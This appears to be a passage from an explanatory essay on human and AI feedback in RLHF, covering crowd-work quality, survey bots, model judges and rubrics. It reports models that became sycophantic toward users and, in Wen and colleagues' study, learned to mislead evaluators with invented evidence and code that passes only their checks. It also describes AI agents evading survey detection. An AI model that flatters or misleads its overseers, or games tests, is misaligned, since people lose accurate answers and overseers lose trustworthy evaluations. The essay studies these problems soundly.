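OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse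 because they can favour agreeable answers.

The update had also done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The combined judgement of a very large number of users was wrong, and a few careful testers were closer to the truth. OpenAI's account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings, since several things changed at once.

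### Answers that convince without being correct

People can still notice when a model learns to exploit errors that only the reward model makes, but the danger is greater when people make the same errors. Stiennon and colleagues saw the first case when they trained models harder and harder against an early reward model. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

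Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often people approved wrong ones. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

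| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Most evaluators did worse on the trained model's answers, from 71% in the first row to 90% in the third, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes for both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

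The models improved at the things people check. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited more believable invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. One program written by a trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator tried.

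In the first row, evaluators approved less than half of the wrong answers before RLHF and more than half afterwards, and above half, majority voting no longer helps. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of 11 readers would have approved 27% of them before training and 85% afterwards.

The experiment has important limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Training for the third row used only a rule designed to resemble how people check programs, not human judgements. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But Wen and colleagues also trained control models on whether answers were actually correct. Those models improved, and they misled people far less often, so the problem was probably the flawed reward rather than RLHF itself.

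### What crowd-work research had foreseen

Eickhoff's paper, published before OpenAI's first project on text, showed that a badly designed form can push people towards the same mistake, that voting doesn't remove the mistake, and that systems trained on the labels perform worse. It gave readers good reason to test preference forms for shared biases. But they could not have learned from it which biases to expect, because length, confidence and flattery hardly matter when people judge whether a news article is about a given topic.

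Crowd-work researchers had little reason to study items that change to suit their judges. Eickhoff's documents stayed the same however workers labelled them. In crowd work, it was workers who learned to get around checks, whereas in RLHF the model that produces the items can learn to get around the annotators.

Early quality checks can overestimate how accurate annotators will be later in a project. An annotator who can be fooled by invented statistics may do well at the start because the model doesn't yet invent them convincingly. Measured accuracy then falls as training continues, although the annotator hasn't changed. Developers therefore need to measure annotators' accuracy again on the output of each new model.

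### Which remedies researchers have tested

Researchers have tested length control most thoroughly. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the WebGPT training, including three to the reward model or its data. The last column shows how often simulated annotators preferred the result to that of standard training, so 50% means the two were judged equally good.

| Change | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Average answer in tokens | Preferred to standard training |
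|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| Balance the data so that longer answers win no more often | 52.6% | −0.13 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Add pairs in which the loser answers a different question | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Train only on pairs the reward model finds hard | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |

Balancing the data left the WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. On a dataset of technical questions, balancing led to shorter answers that the simulated annotators preferred. Adding mismatched pairs worked best for WebGPT, probably because it gave the reward model something other than length to learn. Penalising length directly made training fail on two of the three datasets. The simulated annotators were language models that may favour length themselves, so these results still need checking with people.

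The evidence for the other remedies is less direct. Wen's readers had the passage beside the answer and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, but they had too little time to read it all. None of these studies compared evaluators with and without the source, or gave them different amounts of time. Showing the source probably helps only if annotators have time to use it and someone other than the model chooses the quotations, since the trained model had learned to pick misleading ones.

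A separate question about facts isn't enough either. Hosking's crowdworkers had one and still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. They also marked answers to the wrong question as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts separately from relevance. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) also found that judging several criteria at once lets one judgement affect another. A developer can avoid this by having some people check the facts and others give the overall score. When the same people did both in Hosking's study, their overall scores reflected specific errors more strongly if they had looked for those errors first.

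Some evidence supports expert review, although the experts in Hosking's study were the researchers themselves. The correct answers for Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that time and care may matter as much as qualifications. Experts can share a bias too, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs may be just as easily misled. None of these studies trained a model on expert-reviewed preferences to see whether it became less misleading.

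A developer can test for a suspected bias without knowing the right answers. The developer writes two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone or padding, shows each to a random half of the annotators, and compares the ratings. If the more confident version gets higher marks for accuracy, the annotators are responding to its tone. This method only finds biases that someone thought to test for. To find others, the developer also needs people to check a random sample of answers against sources, with no time limit, and then look for patterns in the errors the annotators missed.

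## When a model supplies the judgement

Checking an answer against its sources takes time, and annotators can skip it by pasting the task into ChatGPT and submitting the result as their own. The developer then pays for a human judgement and unknowingly receives a model's. Developers can also openly use a model instead of people to make the comparisons.

### Chatbots in crowd work

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of hidden use of language models. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. General-purpose detectors of machine-written text worked poorly on such summaries, so the researchers trained their own detector on summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed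 and on summaries generated with ChatGPT.

The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. Records of workers' typing and pasting supported these results. The detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and 10 of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract. The sample was small, and the rate may be lower in other tasks because summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

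*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rate on Prolific, about a third of 168 workers. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task to see what reduced the rate. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries.

| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
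|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use chatbots, while also making chatbots harder to use, cut the rate of use by almost half. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was much less useful. Near-certain signs, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT page, identified 31 workers who had, but only 11 of them admitted it. Disabling copy and paste has the drawback of removing one of the best clues to who used a chatbot.

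A requester who measured only quality would have favoured the chatbot users. Their summaries kept more of the abstract's key terms (40.1%, compared with 31.2%) but also resembled each other more. Among the summaries that seemed human-written, those from workers told not to use a chatbot kept fewer key terms.

The 2023 rates are out of date, and chatbots can now read images. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent pilot study on Prolific, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. People also copy text for innocent reasons, but one response included the phrase "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do". Long-term contractors also use AI to do their work. Cox reported in September 2026 that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs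 for doing so.

### Agents that complete whole studies

By 2025, an AI agent, in which a language model operates a web browser, could open a study and fill in every page without anyone pasting text. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one whose answers stayed consistent with an invented person's background and with its own earlier answers throughout a survey. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). This is unsurprising, since researchers designed such checks to catch people who don't read the question.

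Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake responses would have flipped the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. That result depends heavily on how close the polls were.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested an agent that a person sends to a single survey. An agent with its own account on a managed platform would also need a believable history and have to pass checks on its device and behaviour. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. But the distinction between the two kinds of agent is sound, and Westwood's experiment can't show how common agents are.

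Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure that. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several commercial agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed but agents often did. The best one looked for typing that was too fast or too even, or that involved too few keystrokes. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which agents can read but people can't see.

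| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

These estimates could be too high, because a person who looks up an answer and pastes it can also fail the tests. They could be too low if better agents escaped detection. An agent whose designer knew the tests passed all four it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with the human average of 8.2, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost is less of a deterrent in specialist annotation, where pay is higher. A lawyer paid $150 an hour earns about $20 in eight minutes, so automating a task of that length for $6.23 would leave a profit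 of about $14.

A study funded by Prolific found far fewer suspicious responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspect that the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that predates ChatGPT, because they were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders could not test its detector. The two studies disagree about how common the problem is, but both found it was by far the worst on Mechanical Turk.

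Identifying individual agents remains difficult. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate real people who had answered three surveys before 2020. Text detectors did little better than guessing. Patterns across all of a respondent's answers were more useful, since the agents answered more optional questions than people did and wrote answers of more even length. A detector based on four such patterns caught 27.7% of the agents when set to wrongly flag 5% of people. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would flag about 28 agents and 45 people.

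### What this does to data sold as human

Hidden chatbot use is harder to detect in preference data than in summaries, because a click on the better answer leaves no text to examine. It can also make the data look more reliable. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other, and with a popular chatbot, 72% of the time. If a third of annotators submit the chatbot's choice instead of their own, overall agreement rises to 75%. With three labels per comparison, at least two come from the chatbot 26% of the time, so its choice becomes the majority label.

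The same data would be a poor standard for testing models. A model that always made the same choice as the chatbot would agree with honest annotators 72% of the time, but with this supposedly human dataset 81% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such effects by asking respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Ratings averaged 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, people who use AI in surveys may find the practice more acceptable, so the removed ratings could include real human opinions.

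Models may predict an average opinion quite well, but buyers of human data usually want more. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that an agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently without ever having used it. Similarly, a chatbot that says which explanation a tenant facing eviction would find clearer is predicting the tenant's reaction. A vendor that sells this prediction as the tenant's own choice misdescribes the data, even if the prediction is right.

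Some uses of a model are harmless, such as checking spelling or translating instructions, so a requester needs to say which uses are acceptable. For a small test set, it may be worth having people answer aloud in a supervised video call, as Rilla and colleagues suggest. This is too expensive for most training data and raises privacy concerns, but it gives much stronger evidence that a person made the judgement.

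### Using a model openly

A requester who doesn't need a human opinion can save money by asking a model directly. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers classify tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and similar features. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one-thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

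Trained research assistants supplied the correct answers, and the comparison included only texts on which two assistants agreed, which left out many of the hard cases. ChatGPT also agreed with itself more often than people agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence of quality because two runs of one model share its mistakes. The study does show that a model could replace crowd workers in routine classification once people had defined the categories.

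Anthropic had already used model judgements in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes a method for making a model less harmful with a list of written principles:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The retrained model writes two new answers to each request. A model then picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
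3. These choices go into the data for a reward model, and the rest works like ordinary RLHF.

The team combined about 183,000 model comparisons for harmlessness with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, so crowdworkers still supplied much of the data. Using many principles made the reward model more robust, presumably because the quirks of any one wording mattered less. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The few people who wrote the principles were now shaping decisions that many annotators used to make, and the researchers wrote that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

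In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained two models to summarize the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 summary project, one using human comparisons of summaries and the other using a model's comparisons. People preferred the first model's summaries to a baseline model's 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. They had no overall preference between the two.

### Biases of model judges

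A model that evaluates other models' answers is called a model judge. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs of answers, while people agreed with each other on 81%. But these figures exclude ties, and GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. In a separate test with similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude did so 24% of the time. Some judges also preferred answers that repeated a list in different words. Later research found that models tend to favour their own writing, which is a problem when a developer trains a model with a judge from the same family.

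Those models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but developers have continued to guard against the same biases. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used an earlier model as the judge to build 66,000 comparisons of helpfulness for DeepSeek-R1, which it described in *Nature* in 2025. The judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the results, discarded pairs with close scores, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. Crowd-work researchers would recognise all of these precautions. As with human votes, however, repeated verdicts can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

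### When a model seems to outperform people

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audits how research papers report annotation, which meant extracting 26 kinds of detail from them. People first did this for 72 annotation tasks in 41 papers. At least two people worked on each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The researchers then tested six models against the final labels, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best.

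| Comparison | Same answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| Best model and adjudicated labels | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| Best model and individual people's labels | 74.8% | 0.602 |

The first two rows measure different things, so the model's slightly better result doesn't show that it was better than people. The first row compares two people, either of whom may be wrong, so it includes both people's errors. The second compares the model with a standard from which discussion had already removed many errors.

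Suppose each question has two options and people are right 88% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). A model that is right 80% of the time would agree with a perfect standard 80% of the time, so it would appear slightly better than people even though it makes two-thirds more mistakes than they do. It would agree with an individual person 73% of the time, close to the 74.8% in the third row. The real questions often had more than two options, so this example only shows that the figures are compatible with a model less accurate than people.

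The third row is a fairer comparison, but its two measures give opposite results. Alpha here is an average over categories, with each counting equally even if the detail it covers hardly ever occurs. Human agreement on annotators' nation of origin had a negative alpha because that detail was so rare. With 26 categories, a change of about 0.55 in one category's alpha would close the gap between 0.585 and 0.606. The researchers also picked the best of six models on the same papers they used to report its accuracy. They excluded 20 of the original 61 papers, generally because people could not agree on how many tasks the papers contained or found them too complex. The most direct test would compare both the model and each person with labels adjudicated by other people.

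The cost saving is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The human labels cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task. The model processed 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 each.

### Does crowd-work research still matter?

One could argue that these results make crowd-work research obsolete, because models can compare answers cheaply and programs can check mathematical results or run tests on code, leaving no crowd to manage. Mechanical Turk's closure seems to fit this argument, but Amazon's notice gives no reason for it, and the platform had serious problems with data quality. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk, the closure also removed the platform's workers from two other Amazon services for labelling data and reviewing model outputs.

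The argument holds for many routine comparisons. A developer that wants to know which of two summaries is more accurate has much less reason to hire 40 people than OpenAI had in 2020. Findings about approval ratings or piece rates matter less when there is nobody to screen or pay. Developers rarely publish how many human comparisons they still buy, so it is unclear how large the change is.

People are still involved when a model supplies the judgement. Cox describes thousands of contractors working to improve OpenAI's models in 2026. Kunilovskaya and colleagues show how much human work automatic labelling can require. Before the model could process 2,667 tasks, people had to define the 26 categories, revise them after pilot rounds, settle hard cases and check the model's answers. Automatic tests need people too, because someone has to decide what a program must do before a test can check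 it.

A developer who validates a model judge still has to decide whose answers count as right. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If the developer checks the judge against a mixture of their answers, high agreement doesn't show which meaning the judge has learned. The developer would have to define "helpful" first, as with human annotators.

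### Writing criteria for a model to apply

Much of the newer human work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model judge applies to each answer. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could earn. Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training, as Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025).

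A rubric lets a developer use a professional's time more efficiently, because one list of criteria can score any number of answers. But a badly written criterion affects every answer that training produces for that question, whereas a lawyer who misjudges one comparison spoils only one record.

Here is an invented rubric for the tenant who wants to appeal against an eviction.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
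|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Says where to file the appeal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists the documents needed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests free legal advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Answer B gives the wrong deadline, and a tenant who relied on it could lose their home, yet the two answers tie. The lawyer could fix this by deducting 10 points for a wrong deadline. Trying the rubric on a few real answers would probably reveal the fault, just as trial workers revealed gaps in instructions in the *Prototype Tasks* experiment. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study with nine practitioners by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, similarly found that grading outputs led people to change their grading criteria. A rubric that someone writes before seeing any answers is therefore likely to need revision.

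Lawyers and tenants could divide this work as they would for comparisons: lawyers would write the criteria for accuracy, and tenants would write those for clarity. Two lawyers may still disagree about how many points an answer should get for mentioning free legal advice, and averaging their points would hide the disagreement. A model may also learn to mention documents and legal advice in every answer because this earns points, even when the tenant needs neither.

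These are reasonable inferences from older research, which mostly studied people who labelled or compared things. It is less clear whether that research's results on pay and training hold for professionals who write criteria. *HealthBench* compared physicians with the model judge on whether answers met given criteria, which doesn't show whether different physicians would have written the same criteria. A developer could test this with lawyers by having three of them write separate rubrics for the same 50 questions, scoring the same answers with each rubric, and counting how often the top-scoring answer changes.
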